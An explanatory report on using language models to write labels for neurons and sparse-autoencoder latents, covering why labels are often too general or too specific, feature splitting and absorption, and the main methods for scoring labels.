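# Using language models to label neurons and latent directions: how prompts shape the labels, and how to tell when a label is too general or too specific

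## How a language model writes a label for a neuron or a latent direction

Automated interpretability is the use of one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what some small part of another model responds to. A language model is a large network of calculations that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Its designers do not decide what each part of the network does, because training settles that, and a modern model has far too many parts for people to inspect one at a time. Researchers therefore give the job to a second model. It receives pieces of text on which the part is active and returns a phrase or a sentence, the label. (Papers also call it an explanation, an interpretation or a description.)

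These labels are easy to produce, and millions are now public. Many are wrong because they cover much more text than the neuron or direction responds to, or much less.

### Neurons and latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains neurons, and each neuron computes a single number, its activation, for every token. A high activation means the neuron is responding strongly to something in the text up to that point. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in all.

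Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they are active on several unrelated kinds of input. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, which is that the concepts people would recognise correspond to combinations of neurons. Suppose a layer had only two neurons, A and B, and the model used them to represent three subjects. Cooking raises A, French raises B, and computer code raises both equally. Neuron A is then active on both recipes and code, so an accurate label for it has to mention both. The diagonal direction between A and B, however, represents only code.

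A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train to find such directions. Its encoder turns the list of activations *x* into a much longer list of numbers *f*₁, *f*₂, … *f*ₙ, nearly all of them zero. Each entry in this list is called a latent, or in many papers a feature. The decoder then rebuilds *x*, up to a constant, as the sum *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ, where each *d* is a fixed direction. In the toy layer, the SAE could rebuild the activations (2, 2) from the cooking and French latents, each at 2. It could also use the code latent alone, at about 2.8 along the diagonal, and training favours this option because it has fewer active latents. Cooking, French and code therefore each get their own latent, even though the layer's two neurons mix them. Real SAEs are much larger. One that Paulo and colleagues used on Google's Gemma 2 9B has about 131,000 latents per layer,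 of which some 30 to 70 are active on an average token.

In their tests, labels for latents scored well above labels for neurons, even when they kept only the most active neurons at each token. But *NeuronScope* (2026), which proposes labelling neurons in several rounds, still treats polysemanticity as the basic obstacle to labels written in one pass, and some latents may be polysemantic too. Researchers label neurons and latents in much the same way, so "unit" here means either.

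### From corpus to label

Labeling involves three models. The subject model contains the units to be labeled, the explainer writes the labels, and the scorer uses a label to predict where the unit will be active. Researchers can then compare the prediction with the unit's actual activity. One model can serve as both explainer and scorer. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) note in *Automated Interpretability* that the subject model is typically small and the other two are large.

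Researchers first run a corpus of millions of tokens of ordinary text through the subject model and record the activation of every unit at every token. If a unit never activates on the corpus, the explainer has nothing to describe. Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public text collection, through Gemma 2 9B in stretches of 256 tokens. On average, 15% of the 131,000 latents in a layer never activated, and another 15% or so activated 200 times or fewer. On the Pile, a collection closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never activated.

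Researchers pick activating examples, which are short passages on which the unit is active, from the record of its activations. The simplest method is to take the passages with the highest activations, but other methods also sample passages with weaker activations. The explainer, the language model that writes the label, receives these passages with some indication of which tokens were active, along with instructions and a few worked examples.

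Paulo and colleagues illustrate the process with a latent whose activating examples include "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The explainer model's label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and adds, as a qualification, that they often indicate a return or a reversal. Nearly all the passages in the illustration involve going back, so they don't show whether the latent is active on movement in general, as the label's main wording suggests, or only on going back.

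In the last step, a scorer receives the label and a fresh set of passages, some of which activate the unit, and predicts which ones do. In older versions, it predicts how strongly the unit responds at each token. The label's score measures how closely these predictions match the unit's recorded activations.

### The first large attempt

This procedure comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI, who had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), who later reworked the prompt, describe the set-up in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. The corpus was 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the subject model's training data, just under four million tokens in total. For each neuron, GPT-4 saw the five excerpts with the highest single-token activations,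 with the activation value written beside every token. GPT-4 also scored the labels.

OpenAI openly acknowledged that the results were modest. The vast majority of the labels scored poorly, and a little over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had a label scoring at least 0.8. The score is a correlation between predicted and actual activations, so 1 would be perfect. GPT-4's labels were also worse than those people wrote. Overly broad labels have been a known problem since the method was introduced, and the paper's list of contributions credits Leo Gao with noticing it first.

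Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, then read each of the same labels as a strict claim that the neuron is active on all the text the label describes and on nothing else. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates. In causal tests, they found that the neurons played little or no part in how the model handled the concepts named in the labels.

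The low scores were partly due to the neurons themselves, not just to GPT-4. Bills and colleagues also tried labelling directions, starting from a random direction in layer 10, having GPT-4 label it, adjusting the direction to fit the label better, and repeating. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the neurons of that layer. The comparison favours the directions, because the procedure tuned them to the same score used to evaluate them. Still, it suggested that units other than neurons might be easier to describe, and SAEs soon provided many such units.

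### Labelling by the million

Much of this labelling is now done with two tools. One is Delphi, an open library from the research group EleutherAI that accompanies the paper by Paulo and colleagues. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who studied its failures on a research programme in late 2025, call it the current standard for labelling SAE latents. According to its own description, *Automated Interpretability*, Delphi also works with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to reproduce what a layer computes, and it can run the explainer and scorer locally or through a paid service. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, as the explainer and gave it 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each.

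The saving over the first method is large, but its exact size is unclear. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling a million latents at $200. In an earlier post, EleutherAI estimated $1,300 for 1.5 million latents of GPT-2, about four times as much per latent, compared with roughly $200,000 for previous methods. A stronger explainer may not improve the labels much. Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly better than those from Llama in the Delphi tests, although the researchers had tuned their prompts for Llama and acknowledge that this may have lowered Claude's scores.

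The other tool is Neuronpedia, an open website where anyone can look up a unit, read its label and see the text the label is based on. Johnny Lin started it in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of a small GPT-2 model, using OpenAI's data and code. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced pages for more than 64 million latents from ten Gemma 3 models alone, with some of the labels still to come. The site's search function covers 50 million latents and other directions. The site also covers neurons again, with 8.6 million across nine models, according to a November 2026 headline on its blog, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*.

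At this scale, the explainers tend to be small and inexpensive. Many of the site's labels for Gemma come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and some older ones for Llama come from GPT-4o-mini. Parkhamchuk and Payne used Claude Haiku 4.5. The makers of all three models also offered stronger ones.

### What people do with labels

Labels are most often used for search. A visitor to Neuronpedia types a phrase and gets back the latents whose labels are closest to it in meaning. The visitor may then steer the model with one of these latents, which means strengthening or weakening it while the model writes and watching how the output changes. Both search and steering depend on accurate labels. In one case that Parkhamchuk and Payne examined, Delphi had attributed a latent's activity to the preposition "on", but the latent responds to nouns connected with television. Someone searching for television would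 not find it, and someone steering with it to study prepositions would be puzzled by the results.

People also use labels to read circuits. An attribution graph is a diagram of the units that influenced one another on the way to a particular output, and Neuronpedia shows a label for each unit in the graph. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, writes that labels let people understand a latent quickly without reading its top activations. But people who skip the top activations also miss the evidence that would expose a bad label. Claims about a whole model can also depend on the accuracy of labels. For example, Google PAIR, a research team that has published an introduction to SAEs, maps 16,384 labelled latents from Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs, and observes from the map that many of them concern programming.

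The most ambitious use of these labels is auditing models. OpenAI said it eventually wanted to detect alignment and safety problems before and after a model's release, but conceded that its labels were still far from good enough to detect anything like dishonesty. An auditor can miss a relevant unit because its label is too narrow, or because the label is so broad that it sounds unremarkable. Labels that are too broad can also cause false alarms on harmless text.

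Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels by hand for the first 50 latents of an SAE on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They rejected 19, seven of them in a category for labels that are too broad or too narrow. That 38% rejection rate is high for a method that many people use without checking, but it is a rough guide at best, because the sample is small and they used their own criteria, rejecting some correct labels as unreadable.

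### Prompt, examples and form

Even with the same unit and explainer, the label depends on the prompt, examples, and answer format the researcher chooses.

The prompt can greatly change the labels. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe labelling a small OpenAI model trained only on Python code. The site's existing prompts produced labels like "snippets of code", which fit all the text the model handles and so don't distinguish the activating examples from the rest. A prompt written for Python produced labels like "for loop and its iterable".

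The explainer can find only patterns that its examples reveal. Those examples can be the strongest activations or a wider sample, and the prompt can also show other information alongside the text. Lin describes a latent that Neuronpedia's older method labelled "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the explainer. His new method adds a separate list of the tokens that come immediately after the point of highest activation. For this latent, every token in the list was the number 8, and the label became "say 8". The new method also changed the instructions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the list alone, but a capable explainer had missed the pattern without it.

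Some methods restrict the form of labels to keep them short enough to scan. Lin's method forbids padding such as "tokens related to", and it shortened one 23-word label to "sounds". He acknowledges that this terse style may do worse on subtle patterns that span longer texts, though he had not yet found an example.

A later Neuronpedia prompt, *np_acts-logits-general*, gives the explainer fewer instructions. Its recent labels for Gemma 3 27B include the serviceable "browser developer tools", a single "M", and a list of five words beginning with "Shak", for which the shared beginning would have been a better label. Another entry contains many paragraphs of the explainer's working instead of a label. In it, the explainer repeats the rules (three to twenty words, no "words related to"), tries one pattern after another and stops without an answer. The tokens it had to explain included "Lookout",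 "locked", "time" and "DIAG", and there may be no phrase within the twenty-word limit that covers them.

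## What makes a label too general or too specific

A label sorts passages of text into those that fit its description and those that don't. EleutherAI therefore treats a label as a classifier and judges it by how well this sorting matches the unit's activity on the same passages.

### Precision and recall

Call the set of passages that the label covers *L*, and the set on which the unit is active *A*. Their overlap, *L* ∩ *A*, holds the activating passages that the label correctly picks out. With bars standing for the number of passages in a set, two fractions describe the fit:

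precision = |*L* ∩ *A*| / |*L*|

recall = |*L* ∩ *A*| / |*A*|

Precision is the share of the covered text on which the unit is active, and it is low when a label is too general. Recall is the share of the unit's activating text that the label covers, and it is low when a label is too specific. Researchers often combine the two into one number, F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and stays low if either fraction is low:

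F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2|*L* ∩ *A*| / (|*L*| + |*A*|)

EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". (The example originated in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a study of large SAEs trained on GPT-2 and GPT-4, where the phrases are "don't stop" and "can't stop".) The label "the word *stop*" is too general for this latent, and a label that mentions only one of the two contexts is too specific. The counts below are invented and assume a corpus of 1,000,000 passages, of which 1,000 activate the latent.

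| Label | Passages covered | Of these, activating | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word *stop*" | 20,000 | 950 | 4.75% | 95% | 0.09 |
| "*stop* after *won't*" | 300 | 290 | 96.7% | 29% | 0.45 |
| "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" | 1,100 | 900 | 81.8% | 90% | 0.86 |

Even the last label covers 200 passages on which the latent is inactive and misses 100 on which it is active.

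Counting correct answers would not work here because the latent is inactive on nearly all the text. The label "the word *stop*" is correct for 98.1% of passages despite its 19,050 false alarms, while a label that covered no passages would be correct for 99.9%.

F1 avoids this trap but doesn't show which way a label errs. A label with 29% precision and 96.7% recall would also have an F1 of 0.45, and it would need narrowing where "*stop* after *won't*" needs widening. (The scores in common use don't all rank the three labels as F1 does, which a later section takes up.)

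Precision is also harder to measure than recall. Measuring recall requires only passages that activate the unit, which are already on record. Measuring precision requires finding all the passages that the label covers, including those that don't activate the unit. If the label is in plain English, a language model has to read a lot of text to find them. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* avoided this by using a different sort of label, a short pattern of tokens with gaps, which a program can match against text without a language model. The pattern for one latent had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so it was almost always right where it applied but missed nearly half the activating text. Another latent's pattern had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

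### How the two sets can differ

If *L* contains all of *A* and more, recall is perfect and only precision is reduced. *SAGE* (2025), a system that tests a label on new sentences and revises it, found a similar case in which a latent with a broad label was active on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't".

In the opposite case, *L* lies inside *A*, so the label correctly describes some of the activating inputs but leaves out others. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) checked existing labels for latents of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. One label was "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts", but the latent was active on the token "mor" wherever it occurred, including in "morsel" and "morals".

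Often the sets only partly overlap, so the label is both too general and too specific. Another latent that Ronge and colleagues examined had the label "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". It did not activate on the word "coffee" alone, which the label covers, but it did activate after "cup of" and "drank", even when the next word was "poison". Making the label broader or narrower would fix only one of these errors, so it needs a different condition, something like "what follows *cup of* or *drank*".

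The sets may also have nothing in common, which makes precision and recall both zero. The pattern that scored 0.06 and 0.05 is close to this.

### Why no fixed level of detail is right

Units vary too much in breadth for one level of detail, such as a topic or a single word, to suit every label. In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained four SAEs of increasing size together and linked most latents in each larger SAE to a parent in the next smaller one. In one tree, a latent for references to time has a child for daily timescales, which has its own child for "today" and "tonight". The label "references to time" is about right for the top latent but far too general for the bottom one, while "today or tonight" would be far too specific for the top one.

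Sometimes labels at different levels of description each add information about the same unit. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes a neuron in an image model for birds first by species and colour, then by body parts.

In the most extreme cases, a latent is active almost everywhere. Ronge and colleagues found one that was active on 96.67% of all tokens but had the label "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts". Almost any text activates this latent, so almost any label would have high precision, but a label about one topic has very low recall.

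The breadth of a unit also depends on what counts as active. Activation is a matter of degree, but precision and recall require each input to count as either active or inactive, so the researcher has to choose a threshold. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent of GPT-2 small that is mainly active on words such as "weekdays", "today" and "morning", but also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat". If any activation above zero counts, the label "time" misses the political words and loses recall. With a higher threshold, those words drop out and recall improves. But raising the threshold shrinks *A* without changing *L*, so precision can never rise, and it will fall if some mentions of time activate the latent too weakly to pass the new threshold.

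The choice is even harder for polysemantic units, which include most neurons. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical latent that is active only on mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles. The label "proper names" covers both, but also covers millions of other names. The label "Socrates" has perfect precision, and if each subject accounts for half the activity, it has 50% recall and an F1 of 0.67. It would score much higher than "proper names", but it gives readers no reason to suspect that the latent is also active on Los Angeles.

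The obvious label for a unit that responds to two subjects names both, though some methods don't allow this. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to select good latents and instructs it to allow a label with commas only if the listed terms describe a single property. Other methods give a unit several labels, as discussed with other restrictions on form.

For real latents, nobody has a complete list of the concepts a model uses, so it is often unclear whether a latent has two meanings or one broad one. Zhang and Wang point out that the evidence for either reading depends on the level of detail the researcher chose, the test text, the explainer and the scorer.

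### Splitting and shared names

Some labels are too general or too specific because of the SAE, not the explainer. Researchers choose the number of latents, and in a larger SAE several narrower latents often replace a broad one, which is called feature splitting. Ronge and colleagues describe an example from the SAEs that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAE with about one million latents had one latent for San Francisco, the one with four million had two, and the one with 34 million had eleven.

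Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simpler case in Gemma Scope, where one latent is active on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". They don't consider this split a fault in itself, since either a single latent or a pair may be useful, depending on the purpose. The label "words beginning with L" would suit a single latent, but it is too general for either latent in the pair, with good recall and poor precision. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* predicts that overly broad labels will become a more serious problem as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific.

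When labels are less specific than the latents they describe, several latents end up with the same or nearly the same label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, all labelled by people. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% shared a label with at least one other latent. "Plural nouns" was the label for 101 latents. McCann calculates that knowing a latent's label still leaves, on average, about as much uncertainty as choosing among seven equally likely latents.

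Several latents can share a label without the label being too general. The 101 latents labelled "plural nouns" come from two models and 18 layers, and some may be active on all plural nouns. But the people who labelled them added notes to some, such as "algebra contexts" and "scientific contexts", and "plural nouns" is too general for latents like these. In all, 70 of the 722 latents have notes, and 39 of those notes contain hedges such as "mostly" or "except". The labels average about three words, which leaves little room for such conditions.

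The 82.1% figure probably doesn't hold for SAEs in general. Many of the labels concern singular and plural, and McCann attributes Gemma's higher rate of sharing largely to how many of its latents come from the same area of meaning. McCann expects machine-written labels to be worse, but did not test any.

Even different labels can fail to distinguish latents. Ronge and colleagues took five latents from one layer of Llama, all with labels about coffee, and chose ten words or phrases to suit each label. For "references to cafés and coffee culture", one phrase was "coffeehouse playlist". They then compared the latents' rescaled responses to each set. The labels were a poor guide to which latent would respond to what, since the intended latent responded most strongly in only two of the five sets. The test may exaggerate the problem, because it used words with little or no context and at least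 one of the five, the "cup of" latent, depends on context.

### Absorption and hidden gaps

Chanin and colleagues also found a less visible problem, which they call absorption. In an SAE on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 appears to be active on words that begin with S, and it detects them with an F1 of 0.81. But it is not active on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to "short" in its various forms, is active instead.

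This happens because SAEs are trained to keep few latents active. When "short" appears, the SAE has to represent both the word itself and the fact that it begins with S. It could use two latents, but if the direction for "short" also includes some of the direction for "begins with S", one is enough, and the "begins with S" latent can stay inactive without making the reconstruction worse.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial concepts and an SAE with four latents. Each latent matched one concept when the concepts occurred independently. When the second concept occurred only alongside the first, the first latent stopped activating whenever the second concept was present, and the second latent's direction combined both concepts.

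They also checked that the real "short" latent carried the missing information. Switching it off hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other latent. This effect disappeared when they removed the "begins with S" component from the latent's direction. So "the word *short*" may accurately describe the text that activates latent 1085, but it leaves out part of the latent's effect on the model.

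The natural label for latent 6510 is "words beginning with S", but this is too general because the latent is inactive on an arbitrary set of these words, including "short". The explainer is unlikely to detect these exceptions because it receives passages on which the latent is active, and "short" is missing from them along with thousands of other words.

Chanin and colleagues treat the latent as the classifier and the first letter as the truth, so their precision is what this report calls the recall of the label "words beginning with S", and their recall is its precision. F1 is the same both ways. They report that SAEs with few active latents per token tend to learn first-letter latents with high precision and low recall, which means the obvious label for such a latent is too general. SAEs with many active latents per token tend to show the reverse, so the obvious label is too specific.

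Absorption occurred in all of the several hundred SAEs tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. The evidence comes only from first letters, where the right answer is easy to check, but the same could happen with any concept that has special cases. For example, Cao and colleagues describe a hypothetical latent for female names that does not activate on "Lily" because another latent specialises in that name.

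SAEs with a built-in hierarchy may reduce these gaps. The largest one that Luo and colleagues trained scored 0.922 on a standard absorption test, where higher is better, compared with 0.844 for an ordinary SAE of the same size. But the difference was small on an automated test of how well labels predict activity, at 0.869 compared with 0.861.

A hierarchy could also help readers tell apart latents with similar names by showing which parent each belongs to, but it is not yet a reliable way to name them. Luo and colleagues warn that the labels in their trees over-simplify, and that a child can be active while its parent is inactive, so a child's label is not always a special case of its parent's. Cao and colleagues force the parent to be active whenever the child is, but they show that this alone does not guarantee that the two are related in meaning. One latent they studied had no meaning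 they could discern, but it qualified as the parent of many unrelated latents because it was active on 20% of tokens.

### Wrong labels and long ones

A label can also be wrong, and the counts don't always distinguish this from being too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents a method for training explainers, compares two faulty labels: "web development instructions", for a latent that responds to the programming language Dart, and "third-person singular verbs", for a latent that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Test passages written to fit the labels failed to activate either latent. Both labels are far too broad, and the second does cover "Hates", which is a third-person singular verb. Adding a condition about Dart would make the first label nearly correct, but the second names the wrong property, and a better label would not mention grammar.

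A wrong label can even have good precision and recall. Ronge and colleagues found a latent labeled "references to coffee" that is active on the token "coff", and therefore also on "coffin". In a corpus that mentions coffee much more often than coffins, the label might fit nearly all the activating text. When they suppressed the latent and had the model continue a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket", which nobody relying on the label would have predicted.

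A longer label is not necessarily narrower. Neuronpedia describes one latent in terms of "multithreading synchronization", a way of coordinating tasks in a program, and *SAGE* describes it in more detail. *SAGE*'s tests confirmed that the latent is active on locks in Python, C++ and Java code, and inactive on a sentence about locking a door. This confirmation is useful, but the shorter label already excluded door locks.

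A label that listed all 1,000 activating passages in the "stop" example would have perfect precision and recall on that corpus, but no one could use it to search for the latent or predict its activity on new text. "Words beginning with S, except *short*" is readable, but a version with forty exceptions would not be. Parkhamchuk and Payne rejected some correct labels as unreadable when they checked Delphi's output. For a latent with that many exceptions, "most words beginning with S" may be the better label, since it at least warns the reader that there are exceptions.

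## How labels are scored

Researchers score labels in several ways, which differ in what the scorer reads and what it returns. The same label can do well under one method and badly under another, so whether "words beginning with S" is an acceptable label for a latent with thousands of exceptions depends partly on the scoring method.

### Simulation

In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced with their GPT-2 XL labels, the scorer reads the label and a passage and predicts how strongly the unit activates at every token. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a common version. The researchers record a unit's activations on 50,000 fragments of 64 tokens and rescale them to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 writes a label from five of the twenty fragments with the highest activations. GPT-3.5 then uses the label to predict the rescaled activations for ten more fragments,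 five that activate the unit strongly and five random ones.

The score is the Pearson correlation between real and predicted activations. With *a*ᵢ for the real activation at token *i*, *p*ᵢ for the prediction, and *ā* and *p̄* for their averages over all the tokens in all the fragments, it is

*r* = Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*) / √[Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² × Σ(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)²]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means they are unrelated. Chen (2026) points out in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that doubling every prediction, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves *r* unchanged. The scorer therefore has to predict the pattern of the activations but not their scale.

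Over a whole corpus, this correlation is sensitive to both kinds of error. If activations and predictions are each either 0 or 1, and both are rarely 1, *r* is close to the square root of precision times recall. For the invented "stop" corpus, *r* would be 0.21 for "the word *stop*", 0.53 for "*stop* after *won't*" and 0.86 for the label with both contexts, the same order as F1. But nobody simulates a whole corpus, and EleutherAI warns that on small samples rich in strong activations, a scorer could mark "stop" wherever it occurs and still achieve a high correlation. In practice, the method therefore favours recall.

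### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that simulation puts too much effort into predicting how strongly a latent activates. A latent is inactive on nearly all text, so a predictor that correctly identified when it was active, and always predicted its average strength at those points, would account for most of the variation. They therefore prefer methods in which the scorer gives yes-or-no answers.

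In detection, the scorer reads the label and five whole passages in random order, and returns a 1 for each passage that fits the label and a 0 for each that doesn't. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer returns a 1 only if every marked token fits the label.

The prompts for both methods include a worked example with the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The table gives the answers the scorer is supposed to learn from. Three of the passages appear in both prompts.

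| Passage, shortened | Detection answer | Tokens marked for fuzzing | Fuzzing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski | 1 | "tight end" | 1 |
| tackle Byron Bell at tackle and guard Amini | 1 | "tackle", "tackle", "guard" | 1 |
| LSU defensive end Isaiah Washington speaks to the | 0 | "defensive", "to the" | 0 |
| names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* | 0 | not used | |
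| videos not eligible for ads | 0 | not used | |
| offensive line coaches are large, demanding men | not used | "about", "men" | 0 |
| running backs … Defensive end Carroll Phillips | not used | "running backs", "end" | 1 |

The fuzzing answers are easy to follow. "Tackle" and "guard" are positions, while "to the" and "men" are not, so a passage about football still gets a 0 if the wrong words are marked. The detection answers are harder to justify. A defensive end is as much a football position as a tackle or a guard, yet the passage about one gets a 0. In the fuzzing prompt, marking "end" for another defensive end counts as correct. The label is confusing because its first half covers every position and its second half covers only one, so the score depends on which half the scorer applies.

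Researchers usually turn the answers into balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of positive items accepted + share of negative items rejected)

In detection, the positive items are passages that activate the unit. Suppose the unit's record matched the detection answers in the table, but the scorer also accepted the defensive end. It would have accepted both activating passages and rejected two of the other three, scoring ½ × (1 + 2/3), or 0.83. A scorer that accepted everything would get 0.5, the same as guessing, but its plain accuracy could be much higher if most of the passages were activating. EleutherAI's early tests used 50 activating passages and 20 random ones for each label, so a scorer that always answered yes would have been right 71% of the time. Paulo and colleagues used 100 of each, which makes plain accuracy equal to the detection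 score.

Some detection scores are calculated differently. SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, uses the plain share of correct answers, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). Other methods rank passages and report the area under a curve, which is explained below.

The first share in the formula is recall on the test passages. The second is related to precision but not the same as precision. An overly general label lowers the second share only if some of the inactive passages fit the label.

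For fuzzing, EleutherAI took seven activating passages from each tenth of the unit's range of activations and marked the active tokens in five of them and random inactive tokens in the other two. Every passage activates the unit somewhere, so only the position of the marks can be wrong. Unlike detection, fuzzing therefore tests whether the label picks out the right tokens. EleutherAI inspected early results by hand in 2024 and found that scorers handled the correctly marked passages but spotted almost none of the wrong marks, perhaps because the task was too hard for them.

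Chen found a different weakness in the fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia has stored for 500 latents of GPT-2 small. The activating passages were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that didn't use the label and answered yes whenever the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored these labels. The stored runs don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the site's code. If the wrong marks had been placed at random, the rule would still have scored 0.880.

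The language models may not have used this shortcut, since they rarely followed the rule in the few cases where it gives the wrong answer. But a high score on such passages is still weak evidence that the label helped. Chen recommends comparing each score with the same scorer's result when the labels are shuffled between units. In one such check, on natural passages without the shortcut, a commercial scorer averaged a simulation score of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the labels did matter in that case.

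### Embedding and surprisal

Two further methods from Paulo and colleagues require no answers from the scorer. Both score each passage on how well it fits the label, then check whether activating passages score higher than the rest.

To compute the embedding score, an embedding model converts the label and each passage into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. The label acts as a search query, and each passage's score is its similarity to that query. Paulo and colleagues used a small model, with 400 million parameters, and found that one with seven billion made little difference.

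The surprisal score uses a language model's ability to predict text. If a label describes a passage well, the passage should be less surprising to a model that has just read the label. For a passage *x* and a label *z*, the number is

log *p*(*x* | *z*) − log *p*(*x* | *z*₀)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the passage and *z*₀ is a dummy label, "Various unrelated sentences". Suppose the log-probability of a passage about a bank's branches is −60 after the label "text related to banking" and −66 after the dummy label. The difference is 6, and the passage ranks above one for which the label makes no difference. Subtracting the dummy term matters because some passages are easy to predict whatever the label.

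Both methods score their rankings with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen activating passage ranks above a randomly chosen non-activating one. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than random order.

### Writing new texts to fit the label

Generation-based scoring tests a label on newly written texts, whereas the methods above use existing passages. A language model reads the label and writes texts that should activate the unit, and researchers run them through the subject model to see whether they do. EleutherAI had a model write ten texts for each of 300 labels of GPT-2 latents and counted how many activated the latent. For a significant fraction of the labels, the texts failed to activate it. The model may have written unsuitable texts in some cases, but EleutherAI also suspected that the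 labels left out context required to activate the latent.

This is mostly a test of precision. A model given the label "the word *stop*" would write about bus stops and stop signs, and most of its texts would leave the latent inactive. But the label "*stop* after *won't*" could get ten out of ten even though it misses "don't stop", because it wouldn't lead the model to write that phrase. Even if a label covers both contexts, the model might write about only one of them, and then the test would not show whether the other half of the label is right.

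### The four FADE measures

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines generated and natural text and gives each label four scores. Three concern the text that activates the unit, and the fourth concerns the unit's effect on what the model writes.

Clarity measures how well the unit's activation separates texts written to fit the label from passages drawn at random from a natural corpus. Each written text is paired with each random passage, and *q* is the share of pairs in which the written text has the higher activation. Clarity is |2*q* − 1|, so it is 0 when *q* is 1/2 and 1 when *q* is either 1 or 0. Giving *q* = 0 the full score allows for neurons that respond to a concept by becoming less active. Like other generation-based scores, clarity tracks precision.

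Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural passages only. The researchers sample passages with the highest activations and others with lower ones, and a language model rates how clearly each expresses the label, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (clearly). They discard the passages rated 1 and compare the activations of those rated 2 with those rated 0. The score can drop when a label is too specific, because some strongly activating passages may not fit it, or too general, because some weakly activating passages may fit it.

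Purity uses the same ratings, with the passages ranked from highest to lowest activation. At each passage that fits the label, the share of passages up to and including that one that fit is calculated, and purity is the average of these shares. If only the first and third of five passages fit, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and purity is 0.83. Purity is low when many strongly activating passages don't fit the label, so it mainly tracks recall. Puri and colleagues describe it in terms of precision because, like Chanin and colleagues, they treat the unit as the classifier, which swaps precision and recall.

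Faithfulness measures whether strengthening or reversing the unit makes the model write more text that fits the label. Let *R*₀ be the share of continuations that fit when the unit is switched off, and *R*max the largest share at any strength tried. Faithfulness is (*R*max − *R*₀) / (1 − *R*₀), or zero if the result is negative. If 10% of continuations fit with the unit off and 28% fit at the best strength, faithfulness is 0.20. Like the intervention score that Paulo and colleagues propose, faithfulness depends on the model's output, so it is neither precision nor recall.

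One latent in Gemma Scope shows why a single score isn't enough. It responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is "belt". Clarity is low because most texts about belts don't activate the latent, while responsiveness and purity are high because the passages that activate it all contain the word "belt". Only the clarity score shows that the label is too general. Another latent's label correctly describes its main subject, but purity is low because the latent also responds to other things.

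Responsiveness and purity do not correspond exactly to precision and recall. For a third latent, Puri and colleagues attribute low scores on both measures to a label that is too broad. Such a label can fit many passages that activate the latent only weakly, and these lower the purity average when they rank near the bottom.

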